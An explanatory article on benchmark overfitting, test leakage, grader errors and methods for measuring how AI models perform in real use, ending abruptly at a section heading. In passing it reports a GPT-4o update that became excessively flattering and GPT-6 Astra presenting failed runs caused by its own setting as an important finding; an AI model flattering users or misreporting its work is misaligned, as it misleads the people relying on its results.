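# Benchmark Overfitting and the Gap Between Test Scores and Real-World Performance

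## What a test score measures and how it comes apart from performance in use

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, mathematics problems or software bugs to fix, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. Benchmark overfitting occurs when developers use a benchmark to guide their work and, as a result, scores improve more than the ability its makers wanted to measure. Performance in use is how well a model does the work people give it, judged by the outcome they want. Overfitting is one reason a model can score high on a benchmark and still perform poorly in use. Other reasons, such as a faulty scoring rule or tasks that never resembled the work, need different fixes.

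In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks have become central to the release and marketing of new models. They also expect regulators to rely on benchmarks when deciding which general-purpose models fall under the "systemic risk" rules of the European Union's AI Act.

### The held-out test and its conditions

Training adjusts a model's numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. (For a language model, the usual measure of fit is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next; lower is better.) A good fit to those examples proves little about how the model will perform on new ones. *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of the textbook Deep Learning with Python, demonstrates this with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The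 labels are shuffled so that they no longer have anything to do with the images, and a fairly small network is trained on the result. Its error on the training images still falls, but its performance on images kept out of training doesn't improve, because there was nothing to learn except which label went with which picture.

Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called the held-out test set, and score the model on those. *Generalization*, from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares two students preparing for an exam. One has memorized the answers to every past paper, and the other has learned the patterns and gets about 90% right on any paper. The memorizer scores 100% if the exam reuses old questions, so only new questions show which student can do the subject.

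The statistics behind this are short. Take a finished model $f$ and $n$ test examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a right answer $y_i$. The test error is the share the model gets wrong:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x_i)\neq y_i\big)$$

People want to know $\epsilon$, the chance that the model errs on a new case from the whole population of cases. If the test examples are random draws from that population, and the choice of $f$ did not depend on them, then $\hat{\epsilon}$ is an unbiased estimate of $\epsilon$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)/n}$, which is at most $\sqrt{0.25/n}$. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates that it takes about 10,000 examples to be 95% confident that the estimate is within one percentage point of the true value. Tests of models that carry out long tasks are often far smaller.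 With 100 tasks, a score of 70% is compatible with a true success rate from about 61% to 79%, so if the success rate in use falls within that range, its difference from the test score may be due to sampling error.

Chance shrinks as the test grows. Bias does not, and the estimate is free of bias only under certain conditions.

The test examples must not be in the model's training data. When a benchmark's questions, answers or hidden tests (checks that a scoring program runs on submitted code and that the model can't access) get into that data, the score partly measures recall. This is called leakage, or contamination in many papers.

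The test examples must also play no part in choosing the model. Developers try many versions, and they are supposed to compare them on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. Choosing by test score instead is called test reuse. It favours versions that got lucky on those particular questions, even if no test question ever enters training. Dive into Deep Learning notes that overfitting to the test data is hard to detect.

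The test also has to contain the same mix of cases as the work. A random sample of exam questions can only be used to estimate performance on exam questions. If users bring other kinds of cases, there is a distribution shift between test and use, and the formula above does not measure how much it matters. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* attributes many failed deployments to developers who never considered where their data came from or what they would do with the outputs. Matching the cases has become harder now that many tests have a model carry out tasks rather than answer questions. In these tests, the model works in an environment, which is a simulated setting of files, tools, websites or users, through a harness, the software that gives it prompts, tools and attempts. If any of these differ from real use, so do the cases. For example, a coding test might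 supply tidy files and a precise request that a real employer would not.

Textbook treatments mostly also assume that the labels $y_i$ are correct, but even MNIST's training set of handwritten digits contains some wrong labels. Open-ended tasks often have no answer key, so a grader (a program, another model or a person) decides whether an attempt counts as a success. The grader may accept a bad attempt (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false fail). Adding more test tasks does not fix these errors, because the same grader makes the same kind of mistake on all of them.

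### Overfitting in the textbook and on the benchmark

A developer can detect overfitting, in the textbook sense, by comparing error on the training examples with error on held-out examples. Both fall at first. As training continues, training error keeps falling, but held-out error levels off and then rises because the model starts to learn quirks of the training set that make it less accurate on other data. The developer can then stop training earlier or find more data.

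Benchmark overfitting raises the held-out score itself, so the score doesn't reveal it. Suppose a team tries a new mixture of training data, sees the benchmark rise by a point, and keeps the mixture. It then does the same with the answer format, the length of reasoning and the prompts in the harness. Some of these changes make the model better at the work, while others only make it better at the benchmark, and the team can't tell which are which from the score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) says that raising scores is expensive, but developers have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to build a benchmark worth optimizing for.

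A model can show either kind of overfitting and still be an improvement. The best predictive models often do far better on their training data than on held-out data, which is acceptable as long as the held-out error is low. Likewise, if a new model beats its predecessor by 20 points on a benchmark but by only 10 in use, it has overfitted the benchmark but is still the better model.

The right response to overfitting depends on how the developer came to overfit. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of recent Chinese models, distinguishes ordinary benchmarking from leakage, defined above, and from benchmark-targeted training, informally called "benchmaxxing". Benchmark-targeted training means training on material made to resemble a benchmark, or tuning a model to the benchmark's answer format or to what its grader scores highly, without using the test examples themselves.

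| | Ordinary benchmarking | Benchmark-targeted training | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples in training | None | None, but lookalike material | Questions, reference answers or hidden tests |
| Typical sign | Score holds on new or altered tasks | Score drops on new or altered tasks | Model writes out test examples absent from its input |

Some signs of benchmark overfitting are stronger evidence than others. To look for targeted training, the study compared model scores on 89 coding tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark with scores on MaxxBench versions of the same tasks, which had different requirements or starting code and tests updated to match. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Targeted training could explain these drops, but so could memorized solutions to the original tasks, and some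 of the difference may only mean that the altered tasks are harder. Verbatim reproduction of a benchmark is much stronger evidence that a model has memorized it. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a base model (one not yet trained to follow instructions), answered a programming question from a public benchmark and then reproduced the next four questions in order, including reference solutions and a typo from the original.

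### Splitting a gap into parts

One way to break down the gap between a test score and performance in use is to fix one failed condition at a time and measure how far the score falls after each correction. The following figures are invented.

| What the evaluator measures (invented example) | Score | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark as published | 84 | |
| Fresh tasks of the same kind, same grader | 76 | 8 |
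| The same fresh tasks, graded correctly | 68 | 8 |
| Real tasks, judged by the outcome users wanted | 50 | 18 |

The whole gap is 34 points. The first 8 come from leakage and test reuse. A fresh test consists of new examples that someone makes by the benchmark's own recipe after the model's training has ended, so the model cannot have met them and nobody can have selected the model by them. (Chance has to be ruled out too. With scores like these, a difference of 8 points exceeds two standard deviations only if each test has about 200 tasks or more.)

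Grading errors account for the next 8 points. The grader accepted attempts on 76 of every 100 fresh tasks. Careful checking might find that 10 of those attempts were bad and that 2 of the 24 it rejected were good, which would leave 76 − 10 + 2 = 68. Because the 8 points are a net figure, a poor grader's errors of both kinds could cancel out and produce no drop at all.

The last 18 points come from a mismatch between the test and real use. The tasks or the environment differed from those users work with, although the tasks were new and the grading was correct.

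Targeted training can widen this last part without changing the others. If the developer now trains on thousands of synthetic tasks in the benchmark's style, the first three scores might rise to 90, 82 and 74 while performance on real tasks stays at 50. The gap would then grow from 34 points to 40, and all of the growth would be mismatch. The fresh test would not detect it, because its tasks are made by the benchmark's recipe and share the style the developer trained for. Training aimed more narrowly at particular well-known tasks would show up on the fresh test, which is roughly what the MaxxBench comparison was meant to detect. Each drop therefore shows the step at which points are lost, but the same cause can contribute to drops at more than one step.

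Overfitting is only the part of the gap that appeared because developers used the score to guide their work. A benchmark that no developer had ever looked at could still have a lenient grader and unrealistic tasks, and models would do worse in use than on the test. Estimating how much of the gap is overfitting requires more than a single set of four numbers, for instance the same four for an earlier model as well.

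### Why benchmarks worked anyway

Benchmarks have been useful and have influenced the whole field, which is a little surprising given that developers have openly broken the rule against reusing tests for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two examples. In 1987, a US defence agency's first benchmark for automatic speech-to-text showed that the state-of-the-art AI of the day did no better than "dumb" statistical methods, and the result helped bring on a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and set off the boom in deep learning. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how benchmarks grew from a tool for funding decisions into the "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new method largely by beating the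 best previous score.

The phrase "iron rule" comes from Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, who in the Quanta interview calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." The argument is easiest to follow in his short essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Statistical theory called for keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet, where anyone could download them and try again as often as they liked. In theory this should have ruined the tests, but ImageNet kept supporting real improvements for nearly a decade.

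Hardt's explanation is that benchmarks are good at ranking models, although the theory promised something else. Models keep their order from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures do not carry over, even when the datasets are similar. In a severe test of this, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. They trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, and the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2026), the book that grew out of this work, therefore treats rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks, ahead of the evaluation of any one model.

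This is good evidence, but it comes from image classifiers that all learned from the same training set. Language models learn from huge, differing collections of web text, and Hardt accepts that this threatens the rankings too, since a worse model may have trained on more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave zero credit for every leaked example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went from first to last among four base models. That correction is harsh, since the model could perhaps have solved some of those examples without the leak, but a ranking that depends so heavily on leaked questions is weak evidence of which model is better.

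A buyer cannot tell from a ranking, even a sound one, whether the top model can do a particular job. That depends on the model's absolute level of performance, which Hardt found does not transfer.

Diagnosing a gap has to start with measuring performance in use, because without that measurement the gap is only suspected. The next thing to check is leakage, since a model's score on a test it has already seen is little evidence of how it will do on anything else. After that comes test reuse, which inflates scores even when the training data are clean. Then come the environment, which determines what cases the model meets, and the grader, which judges what the model did there. Loss curves need separate treatment because they involve no grader or simulated setting, but they can still track how well a model fits one body of text rather than the world. OpenAI and Anthropic have published curves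 that could be used to examine this. It is possible to say how much of the gap is overfitting only after all these checks.

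## Measuring how a model performs in use

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) analyses 28 deployments in education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which systems did well on tests but badly in use. Some developers had measured a convenient stand-in for what users wanted. For example, coding assistants with high pass rates on programming benchmarks put security vulnerabilities into nearly 40% of their solutions. Other systems helped people finish a task but left them no better, or even worse, at doing it alone. In a few cases, results were good on average but poor for one group. A system for allocating extra medical care enrolled too few Black patients because its developers had used cost as a stand-in for need.

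Mondal and Bhardwaj chose these cases rather than drawing them at random from all deployments, so the collection is good evidence that gaps occur and of the forms they take, but not of how common they are. Several cases also concern older predictive software, such as the COMPAS score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, rather than generative AI. Confirming a suspected gap in a particular deployment requires measuring performance there.

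There are four main ways to measure how a model performs in use, from least to most expensive: grade a random sample of real requests, run the model alongside the current process without using its outputs, release it to a random share of users, or run a randomized trial that measures the outcome of interest.

### Grading a random sample of real requests

The evaluator draws requests at random from the log, collects the model's answers, and asks people who know the work to judge each one against a standard written beforehand. This gives an estimate of the share of requests the model handles successfully.

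Suppose the evaluator samples 400 requests and the judges accept 240 of the answers, or 60%. The 95% interval is

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{400}} = 0.60 \pm 0.048,$$

or about 55% to 65%. If the same model scored 80% on a benchmark of 500 similar questions, the gap is 20 points, and sampling error in the two figures together leaves it somewhere between about 14 and 26. That is enough to establish a gap, though overfitting is only one of several possible explanations for it.

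Narrowing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 2,300 requests. The margin is wider for small subgroups. If only 40 of the 400 requests concern refunds, the success rate on refunds is uncertain by about 15 points in each direction, so a serious weakness there could easily go unnoticed.

The formula also assumes that the requests are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose the 400 requests come from 50 users, eight from each, and each user's requests tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.2. The sample holds about as much information as 167 independent requests (400 divided by 1 + 7 × 0.2), and the interval widens to roughly 53% to 67%. Taking one request per user avoids this, but it gives light users the same weight as heavy ones.

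A usage log contains only the requests people thought worth making. Once users learn that a model handles spreadsheets badly, they stop sending it spreadsheets, and the measured success rate rises although the model hasn't changed.

Rare cases of serious harm are easy to miss too. If none of the 400 sampled answers did serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 750 cases a month for a service with 100,000 monthly requests. A plain success rate also counts a typo and a ruined analysis as the same failure. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an older OpenAI coding model, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition and had it write 20 separate scripts. Three did not run, eight were about as accurate as a mid-ranked human expert, and two had typical errors of more than 100 billion standard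 deviations. A single run could have produced any of these results, so it is worth running some of the sampled requests several times and recording the size of each error.

The hardest part of measuring a model in use is judging its work. Ideally, the judges are the people who would have to use or maintain that work, and they can be much stricter than an automatic check. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source software projects, counts a fix as successful if it passes the project's tests, which have faults of their own. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes for three of those projects. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. METR allowed for the maintainers' general strictness, since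 they also rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. The AI systems, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. The study is therefore good evidence that passing the tests overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but weaker evidence about what those systems could have achieved with feedback.

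Expert judges are expensive, which makes AI judges appealing. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to use one for the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects on which people compare an AI's work with a paid professional's. The Center built an AI judge that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It tuned the judge on older models until its acceptance rate roughly matched the human rate of 3.3%. On newer models, the judge accepted far too many projects. It accepted 17.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of those by Anthropic's Opus 4.8, where people accepted 8.3%.

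When most of the work is bad, a judge can produce errors this large by wrongly accepting a small share of it. Accepting about one bad project in nine would raise Opus 4.8 from 8.3% to 18.8%. One project shows how a judge could be fooled. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, which a judge could see only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it was usable for comparing models but not for estimating how often a client would be satisfied.

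### Running the model silently beside the present process

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the model receives a copy of every live case while staff or the existing software carry on as usual. The evaluator stores the model's answers, but nobody acts on them. This measures how the model would have done on all cases, including awkward ones that users might never have brought to it, and allows a direct comparison with the process it would replace.

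When the model and the staff handle the same cases, the comparison needs a smaller sample than one between separate groups. Cases where both succeed or both fail add nothing to the difference. Suppose that, of 1,000 cases, only the model succeeds on 60 and only the staff succeed on 90. The model's success rate is then 3 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 5.4 points. If the model and the staff had each handled a different set of 1,000 cases, with success rates around 70%, the margin of error would have been about 4 points either way, and a 3-point difference could have been chance.

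Silent runs work best when the right answer later appears in the records. A hospital can compare a model's warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with records of which patients later developed it. Mondal and Bhardwaj discuss the widely used Epic Sepsis Model, which had done well in its maker's validation. An outside evaluation found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients.

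Often, though, the existing process determines which outcomes can be observed. If a bank's staff refuse a loan that the model would have granted, nobody finds out whether the borrower would have repaid. The evaluator may then measure how often the model agrees with the staff, which penalizes it for being right when they are wrong. A silent run also leaves out the effects of people reacting to the model, such as by asking follow-up questions, misreading its answers or trusting it too much. This hardly matters for a program that sorts invoices, but these reactions could largely determine how well a chatbot performs in use.

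### Releasing it to a random share of users

The next step up is an A/B test, in which a company gives the model to a random share of users, keeps everyone else on the old system, and compares the results. The test shows how people react to the model. Because the company assigns users at random, any other differences between the two groups are due to chance.

Small effects require a lot of users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $\delta$ in a success rate $p$, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

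$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

users. With a starting rate of 60%, detecting a 5-point change takes about 1,500 users in each group, and detecting a 2-point change takes about 9,400. It is better to randomize by user than by request. Someone who gets the new model for one question and the old one for the next will carry habits from each to the other.

The value of an A/B test depends on the behaviour it records, which is usually something easy to log, such as whether the user clicked a thumbs-up, came back the next day or asked for a human agent. None of these is quite the outcome the user wanted. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after a test on a small share of users suggested that they liked the new version. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The test probably measured what users liked,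 but it didn't measure whether the answers were good.

Such tests also tend to be short. Users may try a new feature out of curiosity and then drop it, or take weeks to learn to use it well. In either case, their behavior in the first two weeks is a poor predictor of their behavior over the following year.

### A randomized trial on the outcome itself

In a randomized trial, the evaluator randomly assigns who gets the AI and directly measures the result people care about, such as how long a job takes, whether a diagnosis is correct or what a student remembers a month later.

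METR ran one of the best-known trials of this kind in 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. A survey of the same people would therefore have got the direction of the effect wrong, which is a strong reason to pay for a trial.

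The interval is wide because some tasks take minutes and others take many hours, and that variation is much larger than the effect of the tools. Halving the interval would have taken about four times as many tasks, or roughly 1,000. The trial also covered only people who knew their code extremely well and so had the least to gain from help.

The result is now out of date as a description of AI coding tools. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. The developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers were holding back work they expected AI to speed up, so the tasks with the most to gain never entered the trial. Many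 developers had also started running AI agents on several tasks at once, which makes time per task a poor measure because a developer may take longer on each task and still finish more in a day.

METR has since tried to measure the effect of AI on a whole company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusion that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. This was not a randomized trial, and outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also estimates a change in the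 pace of progress, rather than in the time a developer spends on a task. Still, the 19% slowdown is not good evidence about the tools of late 2026.

A trial can also reveal a gap that appears only when people and the model work together. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them which condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the group without them. In the conversations, users often left out important details and did not always include the right condition in their final answer when a model mentioned it, which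 partly explains the gap.

Overfitting can't explain that drop, because the models had just handled the same scenarios. The drop came from the interaction between the model and the person. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages may not apply to them. The participants were also imagining an illness from a written description, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse.

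Even a trial can measure the wrong outcome. Mondal and Bhardwaj define the utility of an AI system as a change in what a person can do:

$$U = C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}$$

Here $C$ is a list of measurements of the person's capability, such as the quality of their decisions or how much they remember. The answer depends on what goes into $C_{\text{before}}$. If it is the person's ability before they ever used the system, $U$ measures lasting change. If it is what they can do today without help, $U$ measures assistance in the moment. A student could gain a great deal on the second measure and lose on the first. (A simple before-and-after difference also includes whatever the student would have learned anyway, which is why the trial needs a control group.)

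Trials are also slow. By the time researchers have recruited participants, run the trial for months and reported the results, the developer has often replaced the model. An organization that has to decide this quarter is usually better off grading the model's answers to a sample of its own requests and saving trials for decisions that are hard to reverse.

### The newest results on real work

Few organizations publish measurements of their own deployments. The closest public substitutes are tests in which AI models attempt real jobs and people judge the results. The Remote Labor Index is the largest such test with current results. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, it contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Its main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which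 human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

| Model | Reported | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the benchmark's release | 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% |
| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figures, which come from Anthropic, the maker of Opus and Fable. With 240 projects, the 95% interval for Fable 5.2 is about 35% to 48%, so its lead over the others is far too large to be luck. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

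This gap has narrowed very quickly. In about a year, the best model went from satisfying the judges on one project in 40 (2.5%) to two in five, so the earlier figure is badly out of date as evidence that AI can't do paid work. Some of the improvement came from better test conditions. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety gave models up to 24 hours per project and added a second AI agent to criticize the work until it improved. It also gave Fable 5 a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50. Businesses can get these gains too if they are willing to pay for the same arrangements.

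The index is still a benchmark that developers can target, and its projects are not a random sample of any employer's work. It also gives little help in predicting which jobs can safely be handed to a model. Models did not fail more often on the projects that took professionals longer. They could not do some work that is quick for a person, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some jobs that take a person hours.

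Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models by giving them its own staff's regular tasks and grading the output as it would grade an employee's, a method almost any employer could copy. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the items on the grading lists. Yet Epoch would have rejected the output for every task or sent it back for revision, so counting finished tasks instead of items would give a success rate of zero.

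In one serious mistake, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about those models. The leading models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment.

Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it in daily work. Removing mastered tasks makes sense for a test meant to show what models can't yet do, but it means the average score understates how much of the job models can take over.

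A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six models it covered, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch sets for employees. This is consistent with Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because freelance projects come with a brief and all the necessary files, while Epoch's tasks require the model to work out the context itself and come from a single, rather demanding employer.

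*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest tests of public models on tasks relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the models kept improving exponentially on some abilities but were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. An employer whose work mostly requires judgment should expect a larger gap between test scores and real-world performance than one who commissions self-contained projects, even if both use the same model.

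## Checking whether test questions leaked into training

Most benchmarks are public, and developers train language models on as much of the web as they can collect, so test questions can get into training data by accident. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) describes the direct route, in which a web crawler downloads the benchmark's own files. Crawlers also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that quote the questions.

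Programming benchmarks can also leak through public code repositories. Their makers often take the hidden tests from the open-source project that a task comes from, so a model trained on the project's code may have already seen them. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, audited 98 tasks from the SWE-Milestone benchmark. In 25 of them, a test depended on a name or file path that the instructions never gave and that an agent could not work out. An agent that remembers the project's code can supply the missing name or path.

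Copies of test questions also enter through datasets that developers add to the web text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, mentions public datasets that include test questions and synthetic data built from benchmark problems. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also lists distilled samples, meaning text written by one model and used to train another. Many of these copies are paraphrases or translations, which are hard to find.

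Leakage can also happen in post-training, when a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. One of its post-training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word, even though the Olmo team had screened its data for test questions. The team had reported a ZebraLogic score, and has since fixed the error.

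### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the test questions, usually by comparing n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or word fragments. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus in 36 languages, sets out the steps. The searcher puts every test question into a standard form, cuts it into overlapping runs of 8 to 13 words, and stores them in an index. The searcher then processes each training document the same way and removes any content that matches.

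Searching for shorter runs of words catches more edited copies of a question, but it also flags more harmless documents that share a stock phrase with the test. A 30-word question contains 18 runs of 13 words. If someone changes only the 10th and 20th words, all 18 runs contain a changed word, and a 13-word search finds nothing. An 8-word search would still find seven intact runs.

A match shows that some of the test's wording was in the data, but not that the model learned the answer or that its score rose as a result. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes two ways to measure the effect. One is to score the model again without the matching questions, and the other is to delete the matching text (here 0.13% of the rows) and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Retraining measures the effect of the matched text directly, but that experiment used a model of only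 1.34 billion parameters. Repeating it for a leading commercial model would cost far too much for a routine check.

Finding no match is weak evidence that the data are clean. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for semantic duplicates, their term for training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words, or a more general problem that includes it. They found at least one for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They tried the filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team have described, along with standard alternatives. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 11% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP.

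The MBPP figure is less worrying than it sounds. One exercise in the benchmark is to flatten a nested list, a common programming task. A model that learned to do this from ordinary code has learned something useful, and it is debatable whether that should count as leakage.

Spiesberger and colleagues got a more worrying result when they trained Olmo 3 on such duplicates, using reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by just as much on the other half, which the model had never seen in any form. When reworded copies made up only 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated for real training data, scores on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on material that was only similar in topic barely changed the score.

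The researchers found no copies of MuSR in the Olmo data they searched, so their result is evidence that leakage can inflate scores, not that it inflated Olmo 3's own MuSR score. They also wanted to show that the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks, but the comparison test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A modest gain in general reasoning might not have shown up on that test.

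Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt scores calculated after deleting leaked questions, because training on those questions can also raise the score on the questions that remain. It weakens the retraining result above too, since a 13-word search misses reworded copies, which would have stayed in the training data.

### Testing a model whose training data are secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of leakage in the model's behaviour. (They can also search the web. Reddy and Karmakar found substantial wording and the right answer for 13.8% of 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects. But this only shows that a model could have seen those questions.)

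One sign of a leak is an unusually low cross-entropy loss on the test questions. A loss of 1.5 corresponds to a typical probability of 22% per token (a word or part of a word), and a loss of 0.5 to 61%. Some questions have a low loss simply because their language is predictable, so the evaluator needs to compare the result with the loss on new questions in the same style. The developers of Skywork, a Chinese language model, had GPT-4 write such questions in 2023. If the loss is much lower on the real test, the model has probably seen the test or something close to it, though the new questions may just be harder to predict. The check requires the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

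Another method is to give the model the first half of a test question and ask for the rest. If the model exactly reproduces an odd choice of names and numbers, it has almost certainly seen the question. Completing a standard phrase is weaker evidence, because the model may be relying only on its general knowledge of English. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* raises this objection, since the first half of a question already gives away part of the second.

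A variant used by Reddy and Karmakar shows how much the choice of baseline matters. They hid either a wrong answer to an MMLU question or one word of the question, and asked the model to supply the missing text. They counted 72.5% of questions as memorized on average across six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. But for the missing words, they compared the models with random guessing from the whole vocabulary. The rest of a sentence usually narrows the choice to a few words, so a model can beat that baseline without having memorized the question. Reproducing a hidden wrong answer exactly is better evidence of memorization, although some wrong answers are easy to guess too. The models did this in only 14.2% of cases.

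A fresh test avoids having to interpret probabilities and completions, as long as its questions are as hard as the originals. The best-known example is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. They had people write more than a thousand new arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school word problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 questions in each test and scores around 80%, sampling error alone could produce a difference of about 3 points, so it could explain a drop of 1 or 2 points but not one of 8.

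GSM1k is now mainly of historical interest, because GSM8K is too easy to separate the best current models. The method is still useful, but a lower score on the new questions does not by itself show that the old ones leaked. Test reuse, benchmark-targeted training, or new questions that are slightly harder than the old ones can also cause a drop. The lack of a drop doesn't rule out leakage either, because leaked questions can also raise scores on unseen questions of the same kind, as they did on MuSR.

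Rewording existing questions takes less work than writing new ones but is also less reliable. When Reddy and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but it rose by 8.9 points for GPT-4o, which had written the new wording.

### Letting a base model keep writing

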